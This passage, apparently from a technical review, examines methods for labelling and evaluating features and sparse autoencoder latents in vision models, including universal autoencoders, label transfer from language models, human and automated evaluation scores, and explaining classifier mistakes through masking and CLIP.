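where M is the number of models and p_i is model i's share of the latent's activations above a threshold. A latent that fires equally often in all three models scores 1. One that fires equally in two and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3 = 0.63, and one that fires in a single model scores 0. More than 1,000 latents were at the top of the scale, and a second peak lay near 0.6.

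A latent can fire equally often in all three models but on different patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often the models activated a latent together. For the 100 or so most important latents, this happened 50–80% of the time. Overall, it happened for 27% of DINOv2's activations, 33% of ViT's and 34% of SigLIP's. So on most patches where one model activates a latent, at least one other model doesn't, and a label that fits the first model may not fit the other.

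Some latents fired only for DINOv2, on converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the corners of boxes, so no other model in the set could have supplied labels for them. Existing labels may not carry over to the universal latents either. When Thasarathan and colleagues compared the universal latents with those of a separate sparse autoencoder for each model, only 23% (SigLIP) to 38% (ViT) had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Two ordinary autoencoders trained separately on the same model might also differ, so comparing them would provide a useful baseline.

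### Shared latents with different meanings

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) shows how a latent can have different meanings in two models even when reconstruction succeeds. Suppose model A represents cats with latent 12 and model B represents them with latent 40. Both sets of writing weights can learn to produce the activations for a cat from either latent. Each model's code then reconstructs the other's activations perfectly, but latent 12 never fires for a cat in model B, so its label doesn't apply there.

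Dhimoila and colleagues tested a universal sparse autoencoder on the same three kinds of vision model. It scored 0.731 for translation, which measures how well one model's code works for reconstruction and classification in another model's space. It scored only 0.435 for concept consistency, which measures whether a classifier that uses one model's latents still works with the same latents from another. Adding a penalty on the difference between the two models' codes for the same image, along with other terms, raised consistency to 0.795 without lowering the translation score, even though only one training example in 100 was a matched pair.

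They also showed eight volunteers the top images of a latent in one model and asked which of two image sets came from the same latent in another model. With separately trained autoencoders, the volunteers were right 51.7% of the time, which is near chance. For aligned latents on which a classifier transferred well, they were right 66.5% of the time. So even when two latents score well on the automatic test, it is quite uncertain whether a person would give them the same label.

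*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces the models to use the same latents. It adds up the models' scores for each latent, and every model then activates the k latents with the highest totals. If model A scores two latents 5 and 1 and model B scores them 1 and 4, the totals are 6 and 5. With k = 1, both models use the first latent, even though B scores the second higher.

One way to compare a latent's meaning in two models is to count the annotated labels among its top 50 images in each. The overlap is the sum of each label's smaller count divided by the sum of each label's larger count. If a latent's top images have 40 cats and 10 sofas in one model and 30 cats and 20 dogs in the other, the overlap is 30 / (40 + 10 + 20) = 0.43. For a DINO model and CLIP's image and text encoders, the average overlap was 0.80 with SPARC and 0.22 with a universal sparse autoencoder.

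The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The universal autoencoder fitted DINO badly in this test, explaining only 11% of the variance even from DINO's own code. SPARC also uses all the models to choose the active latents, so some of the agreement is built in. Dhimoila and colleagues found that crosscoders, a related design that adds the models' codes together, scored 0.794 for consistency with the combined code but zero when each model had to produce its code alone. Showing that SPARC's labels hold for a single encoder would require a similar test.

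### Borrowing labels from a language model

Researchers have already labelled many sparse autoencoder latents in language models. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li et al., 2026) reuses those labels for images. Its method, VISTA, trains a linear map from the patches of a vision encoder to the input of a language model, which then answers questions about the picture. The encoder, the language model and its autoencoder stay fixed. Besides the usual objective of predicting the right text, VISTA trains the map so that the autoencoder, which was trained only on text, can reconstruct the vectors for image patches in the language model's first five layers. The active latents then come with labels from Neuronpedia, a public database.

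The assumption here is stronger than FALCON's, because it requires the visual vectors to be sums of directions learned from text. Without the second objective, this assumption often fails, as shown by high reconstruction errors and by patches activating far more latents than words do. The gap closes in the last layers of Gemma 2 but never closes in Llama 3.1 8B. With the second objective, patches resemble text from the first layer.

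Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct labels, because the autoencoder could perfectly reconstruct the output of a map that sent every dog to the direction for "cat". Kravets and colleagues therefore used another model to check each image against the labels of its three most active latents, and counted a match if at least one label described something visible. For DINOv2 with the smallest Gemma model, the second objective roughly tripled the match rate, to 0.63. On sketches, paintings and other pictures unlike the training photographs, the rate was 0.58. The test is lenient, since two of the three labels can be wrong, and there is no baseline with labels from a different image.

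A label can also match the picture but belong to the wrong patch. When a label named an annotated object in the picture, the most active patch lay within that object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA (another self-supervised encoder) and 20% for CLIP. CLIP's figure rose to 64% with a larger Gemma model, so the result depends on the language model as well as the encoder.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Kravets and colleagues took 100 photographs and added the text direction for a new object to the patches showing the original one. The language model's description changed to the new object in 87 cases, and in 59 of them it added no invented details. Without the second objective, the same change worked in only 3 cases. This is good evidence that the language model treats the visual and textual directions alike. But the labels apply to vectors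 inside the language model, and Kravets and colleagues do not trace them back to features or groups in the vision encoder.

The language model's latents also limit what the labels can express. Kravets and colleagues note that a rare visual concept may activate a broader latent. DINOv2's latents for tilted scenes and converging lines would be a hard test. A patch could activate a language model latent labelled "buildings" and count as a match, even though the label missed what the encoder had detected.

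## Testing labels against human judgment and annotated images

A label such as "tennis ball" can be tested by checking whether it fits the images that activate the feature most, whether it predicts the feature's response to new images, and whether the feature responds when someone changes only that concept in a picture. Suppose a feature responds to tennis courts rather than balls. "Tennis ball" would still fit most of its top images and predict many of its activations, because courts and balls usually appear together. Only the third test would reveal the error, because removing the ball from a photograph would leave the activation unchanged.

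### Whether the words fit the example images

Kalibhat and colleagues had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk evaluate FALCON's labels. For each feature, workers saw cropped images that highly activated it (Group A), comparison images (Group B) and FALCON's six best words, and judged which words related to Group A but not to Group B. Three workers rated each of 600 words, and a word counted as relevant if at least two accepted it. By this measure, 84.23% of the words were relevant.

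Kalibhat and colleagues also checked what happens if FALCON keeps only its best few words:

| Words kept per feature | Precision (kept words that are relevant) | Recall (relevant words that are kept) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.62% | 18.72% |
| 3 | 88.89% | 52.77% |
| 5 | 85.60% | 84.68% |
| 6 | 84.23% | 100% |

Recall is 100% by construction when all six words are kept, because raters judged only those six. If a feature responded to dreadlocks but FALCON never proposed the word, recall would still be 100%. Recall for five words is almost as uninformative, because dropping one word at random would leave an average recall of 83.3%. Precision is more informative. The top word was relevant more often than the words below it, so the Word Score does put better words first.

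The 84.23% is less impressive than it looks, because if each of the three raters had accepted three words in four at random, at least two would have accepted a given word 84% of the time. The raters agreed more than random raters would, since their selections overlapped by 79% on average and random ones would overlap by about 60%. The paper is inconsistent about whether raters ticked the related words or the unrelated ones. If they ticked the unrelated ones, every word that a hurried rater skipped counted as relevant. Kalibhat and colleagues planned no control questions, but they used a few features with poor words to check whether raters were paying attention.

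In a second study, raters chose among three explanations for each of 115 features. They preferred FALCON's 86.40% of the time, MILAN's 13.47% and Network Dissection's 0.12%. Network Dissection's share is probably a single vote out of about 800, which would mean around seven votes per feature. Chance can't explain a gap this large.

The study's design might explain part of this result. Raters had to pick the words that best described Group A but not Group B. FALCON had already used Group B to delete words, while the other two methods did not use those images. The relevance study has the same weakness, because it tested the deletions on the same images FALCON had used to make them. New comparison images would have made both studies fairer tests.

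Both studies report results for features, not for groups, so they don't test whether people find FALCON's group labels accurate.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Even a perfect score from raters would not answer the second question, because they saw only the images that activate the feature most strongly. *CoSy* objects to human studies in general on the same grounds, since they measure how well a description fits such images, which may not represent the feature's overall behaviour.

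Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show what goes wrong with a small example. A neuron is active on pets, and the probe images are two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Three scores for four possible labels are:

| Label | Active images that fit the label | Fitting images that are active | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
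| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Showing raters only the active images measures the first column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". The second column doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow, so "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet". Only IoU, the overlap score from *Network Dissection*, is highest for the right label, "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two tests for any scoring method. The missing labels test removes a neuron's correct label from a random half of the images that have it, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. A method passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both among real neurons and among simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

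Only five of 18 scoring methods passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Rating only the active images never detected the extra labels.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 images, and a label fits those 10 plus 10 others. The 10 extra images lower IoU from 1 to 0.5. Another common score, AUC, is the probability that a random active image fits the label better than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. The extra images lower AUC only from 1 to 0.9995, because nearly all of the 9,990 inactive images don't fit the label. This matters a lot for sparse autoencoders, whose latents are designed to be active on few inputs.

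Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced concepts with real broader categories instead of doubling labels at random, which may seem artificial. The two tests also correspond to familiar mistakes. A label that names only one meaning of a polysemantic feature is too narrow, while the label "cat" is too broad for a feature that responds only to cats in cartons.

Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested each method on neurons whose function they knew, such as a classifier's outputs, by measuring how consistently it scored correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, and rating only the active images 0.67, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

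### Pictures generated from the label

Free-text labels are hard to score this way because no dataset marks which photographs contain a "shaggy, corded coat". Like the tests of SIEVE and CSP, *CoSy* instead generates pictures from the label. It usually uses Stable Diffusion XL, with 50 pictures per label in its main checks, and compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with those on a control set of ordinary photographs.

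The first score, AUC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does. The second, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the average activation for generated pictures minus the average for control photographs, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. For example, if the control activations are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the generated pictures give 3.5 and 5, the generated picture has the higher activation in 7 of the 8 possible pairs, so AUC is 0.875. MAD is (4.25 − 2.5) / 1.29 = 1.36.

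The method depends on networks responding to generated pictures roughly as they do to photographs. On four ImageNet classifiers, the output neuron for a class was slightly more active on generated pictures of that class than on real ones, but the distributions largely overlapped. The next check compared correct class names with random ones for 50 output neurons per classifier. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, while the random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49.

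*CoSy* reliably separates right labels from unrelated ones, which is an easy distinction, but it is much worse at detecting labels that are too narrow. If a feature responds to all shaggy dogs, pictures generated from "komondor" will activate it strongly and the label will score almost perfectly. In the missing labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues found that *CoSy*'s version of AUC fell for only 53% of real neurons, and MAD for 60%. They argue that any score based on generated pictures has this bias, because the pictures can never cover everything else that activates the feature. That includes the generated-picture tests that favoured SIEVE and CSP.

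The labels from FALCON and MILAN did badly even on this lenient test. Across the layers of a ResNet-18, both had AUC scores of about 0.5, so pictures generated from their labels activated the neurons no more than random photographs did. CLIP-Dissect scored high throughout. For the final features of a ResNet-50, MILAN scored 0.44 and CLIP-Dissect 0.95.

Raters strongly preferred FALCON's labels to MILAN's, yet both did no better than chance here. A label can describe the top crops well while images generated from it fail to activate the feature, for example because the label names the object in the crop rather than the texture the feature responds to. The comparison also disadvantages both methods. *CoSy* applied FALCON to randomly chosen neurons, many of which FALCON's own thresholds would probably exclude. MILAN's labels include "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator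 can't easily draw.

*CoSy* is still used as a benchmark. *LINE* (2026), which labels neurons with the help of a language model, follows the *CoSy* procedure with ImageNet or Places365 photographs as controls. *LINE* also generates images while searching for a label, so the benchmark scores labels by much the same criterion that the method uses to choose them.

### Asking people to predict activations

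People can also predict how a feature will respond to new images. In the usual task, participants see images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it least, then choose which of two new images activates it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people could succeed by elimination. If the least activating images all show corn, a participant can rule out the new picture of corn without knowing what the feature responds to.

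The control experiment replaced the strongly activating images with ones ranked 25,000th of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. If the task measured only understanding, accuracy should have dropped to chance, which was 50%. It stayed significantly above chance for both models, at 60.0% for a ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32 transformer (46 people, 1,840 trials).

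An earlier study found the ResNet-50 more interpretable than the transformer, with 83% accuracy against 80%. Subtracting each model's baseline reverses the order, with the transformer 27 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50 23 points above its own. This correction is rough, though, because people may rely less on elimination when the strongly activating images are informative.

FALCON's raters could have used a similar shortcut, rejecting any word that fitted Group B and accepting the rest. The same control would test for this by replacing Group A with images that barely activate the feature and counting the words raters still accept, but Kalibhat and colleagues did not include it.

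Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tasks that participants cannot answer by elimination. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and, for each of 559 ImageNet pictures, picked the three latents that mattered most for classifying it. For each latent, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it strongly, nine of the photographs that activate it most, and heatmaps of where it is active. In the localizability task, they clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph. In the semanticity task, they described the latent in a sentence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

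The score for a click depends on p, the share of the heatmap's pixels that are no higher than the clicked one, and on p_μ, the same share for the map's mean value:

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ if p is below p_μ, and otherwise s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ)

A click on a pixel at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 if activation is concentrated in a small area, so that the mean lies at the 70th percentile, and 0.85 if activation is spread out and the mean lies at the 50th. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but uniformly random clicks would average only 0.40 on the concentrated map. The scale therefore gives slightly low scores to latents with concentrated activation.

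They scored the descriptions on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between a description and crops of the nine top photographs, where chance is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent. Plausibility measures only whether the words fit the example images, while clicking on a new photograph tests prediction.

| Encoder | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
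| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The supervised ViT-B, which is the same size as the four newer encoders, beat all of them on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's latents but worst at predicting where those latents would be active. A person's feeling that they understand a feature is therefore poor evidence that its label is correct.

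The size of the gap is uncertain. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and CLIP and DINOv3 both overtook the smaller ViT-S. Choosing latents by their importance for ImageNet classes may also favour encoders trained on category labels.

Encoders with more concentrated activations had more predictable latents, with a rank correlation of 0.91. ImageNet accuracy had no significant correlation with localizability, but the estimate was −0.48 from only six encoders, so there could still be a real relationship. A better encoder doesn't necessarily have features that are easier to name, and the self-supervised encoders that FALCON focuses on may be among the harder ones to label.

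### Asking a language model to predict activations

Human studies are slow, so Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gave the prediction task to a language model. They adapted the autointerpretability score, which researchers had developed for language models, to sparse autoencoders in vision:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on an encoder's patch vectors.
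2. Cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describe every square.
3. Give a language model from the Gemma family the captions for five highly activating images, with the latent's activation on each square from 0 to 10. The model infers a one-sentence label.
4. Give it the label and the captions for ten new images, five highly activating and five random. The model predicts the activation on each of the 160 squares.
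5. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

A high score can still leave part of a latent's behaviour unexplained. Gemma inferred that one latent responds to green vegetation, especially the textures of leaves and grass, and the predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.76. But one of the squares in step 3 showed blue sky and clouds, and the latent's activation on it was 6, the same as on a close-up of a leaf.

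To compare the score with human performance, Chiaburu and colleagues had people do the same two tasks for two latents, one for branches and one for water. They kept the answers of 16 participants. On 14 images, the model's scores and the human scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, which includes both very weak and very strong relationships. The model predicted better than the average participant on both latents, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Both latents have obvious meanings, so the results can't show how well the score works on difficult ones.

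A stronger check was to shuffle the captions between squares. This lowered the average score for 100 latents from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the squares show. Using a larger language model made little difference. The score was 0.33 with both a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 26-billion-parameter one.

Average scores were low for all three types of sparse autoencoder, across three encoders and three datasets:

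| Autoencoder | Latents active per patch | Average score, lowest to highest setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla | about 50% | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28 to 0.43 |

(A matching pursuit autoencoder picks its latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over.)

The first two types were hardly sparse. Each had 12,288 latents, so 20% is about 2,460 active latents per patch, several times the encoder's 384 or 768 features. INSIGHT uses about 12 per patch. The low TopK scores are therefore weak evidence about TopK autoencoders with ordinary settings. The captions may also have lowered the scores. LLaVA describes each square in isolation, and if it leaves out the relevant detail, even a perfect label will lead to bad predictions.

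The sampling in step 4 may have the opposite effect. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation stops passing the extra labels test when half the test inputs are highly activating, because there are too few ordinary inputs to show that a label is too broad. A label such as "plants" could therefore score nearly as well as "leafless branches".

### Scores that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared their score with several that need no labels, including the monosemanticity score. This measures whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. In their version,

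MS = Σ a_i a_l S_il / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over all pairs of different images among the n probe images, a_i is the latent's activation on image i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and S_il is the cosine similarity of the two images in another encoder.

The monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores were not strongly correlated across the 27 settings. On bird photographs, the autoencoder's latents had a lower monosemanticity score than DINOv2's original final-layer features (0.050 against 0.060) but a higher autointerpretability score (0.35 against 0.28), so whether the autoencoder helped depended on which score was used.

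The formula probably explains some of this, because it divides by the total number of image pairs, including those on which the latent is inactive. Suppose a latent is fully active on 10 komondor photographs out of 1,000 images and off on the rest, and the komondors have a similarity of 0.9. Its score is 10 × 9 × 0.9 / (1,000 × 999), or about 0.00008. A useless latent with an activation of about 0.5 on every image would score about 0.075, more than 900 times higher, if the images have an average similarity of 0.3. Consistent with this, the autoencoders with the most active latents had the highest monosemanticity scores.

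Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to show that latents are interpretable. That seems right, but the lack of correlation across 27 settings is weaker evidence than it seems. The share of active latents hardly varied within each type of autoencoder, so any comparison with sparsity effectively has only three cases.

### Matching latents to annotated attributes

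*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) starts from attributes that people have marked in photographs, such as "striped breast", and looks for the latents that represent them. Feature splitting may spread one attribute over several latents, so the paper's algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), looks for a small set of latents that together are active on the images marked with that attribute.

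The algorithm ignores strength and treats a latent as active on an image if its activation is above zero. It measures each latent's match with an F score:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

P is the share of images activating the latent that have the attribute, and R is the share of images with the attribute that activate the latent. F₁ weights the two equally. Klotz and colleagues recommend β = 0.5, which weights P more heavily, because other latents can cover the images that one latent misses.

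Suppose there are eight images, and the first five show birds with striped breasts:

| Latent | Active on images | F₀.₅ with images 1–5 | F₀.₅ with images 4 and 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.88 | 0 |
| B | 4, 5, 8 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| C | 1, 2 | 0.77 | 0 |
| D | 1 to 7 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

FBMP first picks A, which has the highest F₀.₅ with the attribute. It then removes the images that A covers, leaving 4 and 5, and picks B, which matches those best. The set {A, B} is active on images 1 to 5 and 8, and its F₁ with the attribute is 0.91, up from 0.75 for A alone. No images are left to cover, so the algorithm stops. Taking the two latents with the best individual scores would have given A and C, and C adds nothing to A. If FBMP used F₁ instead of F₀.₅ to choose latents, it would have picked D first and stopped at an F₁ of 0.83.

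Klotz and colleagues allow up to three latents per attribute and average the final F₁ over all attributes. Their printed formula for this average combines latents with "and", which would give {A, B} a score of 0, but the algorithm uses "or". They also subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, because a larger set of latents contains more accidental matches.

The result is a named feature group whose accuracy is measurable on every annotated image. A similar test could apply to FALCON's groups, but it would have to combine each group's features with "and", because a group counts as active only when all its features are high.

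### Editing one attribute

A latent can match a concept well only because it responds to things that often appear with that concept. For "sports ball", Klotz and colleagues found a latent whose top four images were all tennis scenes, one of them with no visible ball. To detect such cases, they made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. For example, they used the image editor Flux2 to change a bird's breast from solid to striped while keeping the bird, its pose and the background. After removing failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images. They made another 2,534 pairs by using the editor to remove one kind of object from COCO photographs.

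The test, called TAPAScore, checks whether the latents for the edited attribute switch on or off. A set of latents counts as on if at least one of them is active. For each pair, the change is 1 if the set switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. With Δ_add as the average change for the added attribute and Δ_rem as the average for the removed one,

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose the editor adds stripes to ten images of solid-breasted birds. The latents for "striped" switch on in six pairs and off in one, so Δ_add is 0.5. The latents for "solid" switch off in four and on in one, so Δ_rem is −0.3, and the score is 0.8. The maximum score is 2, or 1 for the COCO pairs, where the editor only removes objects.

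The edits are not perfect. The researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter and rejected 10.7%. The latents also clearly respond to more than the intended edit, since those for unedited attributes changed state in about 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for COCO. Changes in random directions cancel out in TAPAScore, so they shouldn't raise it much.

### Trained and untrained autoencoders

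An interpretability score should be clearly lower for an untrained autoencoder, because its weights are random and its latents have not learned concepts. Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Their matching score was clearly lower in both cases, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero.

Other scores did much worse. The monosemanticity score hardly changed on either dataset. FMS, which is based on a predictor trained to relate latents to attributes, hardly changed for the birds but did detect the difference on COCO. CKNNA measures whether images that are neighbours in the encoder's space are still neighbours in the autoencoder's. It was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones, which is possible because random weights can preserve neighbours without separating any concepts.

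### The effect of dictionary size

Klotz and colleagues trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's vectors of bird photographs, the matching score kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. On COCO, the matching score levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents, and TAPAScore then declined for three of the four types of autoencoder. In the larger autoencoders, the matched latents evidently relied more on things that accompany an attribute than on the attribute itself.

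Across all types and sizes, the two scores were positively correlated for the birds. On COCO, the correlation was close to zero for FBMP and negative when each concept had only one latent. A label that predicts where a latent is active can therefore still fail when only the named concept changes, so the second test can't replace the third.

Klotz and colleagues recommend autoencoders of moderate size, but the best size varies. With DINOv2's vectors, the decline at larger sizes was much milder. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which orders its latents from general to specific as INSIGHT's does, reached its best TAPAScore for birds at the largest sizes. Two types of autoencoder reconstructed unseen bird images less well as they grew, which suggests overfitting to the small bird dataset. An autoencoder trained on millions of varied images might benefit from many more latents.

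The annotations also limit the results. Three of the four top images for "orange upperparts" counted as errors because the birds were orange underneath. The latents had responded to the colour but not its position, so "orange" would have been a good label. The annotated attribute was too specific to count these images as correct.

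## Explaining mistakes with labelled groups

Labels can help explain why a classifier made a mistake. The idea is to find the features that raised the score of the wrong class and read their labels. Kalibhat and colleagues did this for ImageNet pictures misclassified by a linear classifier on top of a SimCLR encoder. Such a classifier has one weight per feature for each class, and a class's score is the sum of the features multiplied by those weights. FALCON looks at the separate products for the predicted class y:

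contribution of feature i = h_i × U_yi

Here h_i is the feature's value on the image and U_yi is its weight for class y. The explanation consists of the labels of the features with the largest products U_yi h_i.

Suppose a photograph of a flying goose has four features, and the classifier chooses between "wing" and "goose":

| Label | Value | Weight for "wing" | Contribution | Weight for "goose" | Contribution |
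| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aircraft, tail | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.50 | −0.4 | −0.20 |
| sky, blue | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| feather, beak | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| grass | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Score | | | 2.00 | | 1.80 |

"Wing" scores highest, and its largest contributions come from the features labelled "aircraft, tail" and "sky, blue". But the sky feature adds just as much to "goose", the correct class, so it doesn't affect which of the two scores higher. Setting it to zero would leave "wing" ahead by 1.30 to 1.10, while setting the aircraft feature to zero would put "goose" ahead by 2.00 to 0.50. FALCON's formula doesn't account for this because it uses only the weights for the predicted class. Subtracting each feature's contribution to the correct class would correct the formula.

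### The goose and the wing

In one real mistake, the classifier labelled a goose "wing", ImageNet's category for aircraft wings. Kalibhat and colleagues suggest that the model may have spuriously associated an aircraft-like shape and the sky with that category. They attribute an error on a picture of a green mamba to the snake being largely hidden, which led the model to focus on concepts like "tree" and "branch". Another picture could correctly be called either "cinema" or "theatre curtain", so the problem is the dataset's single label, not the encoder.

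For a linear classifier, the contributions are exact. If the aircraft feature adds 1.50 to the score, removing it lowers the score by 1.50. Why the feature was high on this goose remains uncertain. Its label describes the probe images that activated it most, but on the goose it might be responding to outstretched wings, any dark shape against a pale background, or the sky. It might also be just as high on flying geese that the classifier gets right, in which case something else caused the mistake.

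The explanation is therefore a hypothesis about the cause. Kalibhat and colleagues did not test it by changing the picture or suppressing the features. They propose fine-tuning such models on synthetic images generated from the relevant concept words, but that training could target the wrong problem if the words are inaccurate.

Looking at many mistakes together doesn't settle the cause either. *FailSAE* (2026) lists the 1,000 sparse autoencoder latents that are active most often in a CLIP model. Of these, 297 were ambiguous (unclear or shared between classes) for correct predictions, compared with 414 for wrong predictions on familiar kinds of images. The ambiguous latents may cause the errors, but a hard picture, such as one of a half-hidden snake, could produce both.

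### Masking the petals

Cao and colleagues tested their explanations by switching neurons off. Earlier work had found that captions of images that ResNet-50 classified as "bee" often mentioned flower petals, which suggested a bias but did not show that petals caused the predictions. In the network's last block, NeurFlow found three groups of neurons for this class, corresponding to pink petals, green backgrounds and bees.

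To measure how strongly a group responds to part of an image, Cao and colleagues divide each neuron's activation by its maximum and take the geometric mean of the results. If three neurons are at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of their maximum, the score is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4, while the ordinary average is 0.57. A single inactive neuron can therefore bring the score close to zero. To limit the effect of outliers, they use only the five neurons closest to the group's centre.

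Most of the images wrongly classified as "bee" scored high for the groups labelled as petals and green backgrounds. Masking the neurons in these groups changed the probabilities drastically, and the network no longer predicted "bee". Masking random neurons had a negligible effect. Cao and colleagues also found the images whose "bee" score fell most when they masked each group. These images showed petals or green backgrounds, which supports both the labels and the claim that the groups influence the prediction.

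They ran a wider test on 50 random classes with ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. This time they masked all the neurons that NeurFlow had selected for a class, either in one layer or in every layer from the classifier down to a chosen depth. This consistently reduced accuracy more than masking the same number of random neurons. The largest gap was in a late layer of GoogLeNet, where masking the selected neurons reduced accuracy to almost zero, while masking random ones had little effect.

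The reverse test kept the selected neurons and masked everything else. Accuracy stayed much higher than when random neurons were kept, though it was unstable when NeurFlow selected only 4 or 8 neurons per target instead of 16. With 20 or 24, the drop in accuracy was negligible in a smaller test on 10 classes. These limits apply to each target neuron, so with a limit of 16, the second layer below the output can have up to 256 selected neurons.

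### What else masking removes

Random neurons are a weak control. Most of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's last block probably matter little for "bee", so masking almost any neurons that do matter would have a larger effect than masking random ones. Masking the group for bees might also change the prediction. A better control would mask neurons outside the petal group that contribute as much to the "bee" score as the petal group does.

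Masking can also remove more than the labelled concept. A neuron can belong to several of NeurFlow's groups, but masking switches off the whole neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to petals and to striped abdomens, and adds 2 to the "bee" score for either. Masking it lowers the score by 2 for an image of a flower without a bee, which looks like evidence of a petal bias. But it also lowers the score by 2 for an image of a bee on a honeycomb. Testing the masked network on images of bees without flowers would reveal this side effect.

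Sparse autoencoder latents may allow more precise changes, but they need an additional control because reconstruction error alone can alter a prediction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets one latent to zero in an aircraft classifier, either at its most active location or at all 49 locations in the layer. It compares the result with suppressing a random latent and with passing the activations through the autoencoder without changing any latents, which isolates the effect of reconstruction error.

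### Checking a classifier through CLIP

A mistake can also arise in the classifier's final layer, the head, which comes after the encoder. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) use CLIP to distinguish head errors from encoder errors. They fit a linear map from the encoder's vectors to CLIP's, as in Text2Concept, and use CLIP's class names to classify the mapped vector. If CLIP classifies the original picture correctly but the mapped vector incorrectly, they attribute the mistake to the encoder. If CLIP classifies both correctly, they attribute it to the head.

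For example, a ResNet-18 misclassified two pictures of ships. CLIP classified the mapped vector of the first picture as a frog, so this was an encoder error. CLIP classified the mapped vector of the second as a ship, but the network predicted "dog", so this was a head error.

The network misclassified 163 of the 5,000 test images in RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. CLIP classified 145 of the 163 correctly, and the method attributed 61 of those errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. To check the method, Hu and colleagues damaged the network on purpose by randomising some of its weights:

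| Where the damage was | Encoder errors | Head errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| In the head | 101 | 4,571 |
| In one block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The first two rows are convincing, but in the third the method attributed most errors to the head even though the damage was in the encoder. This is possibly because the map to CLIP discards whatever made the head predict wrongly, so the mapped vector looks fine although the encoder's own vector contains the problem.

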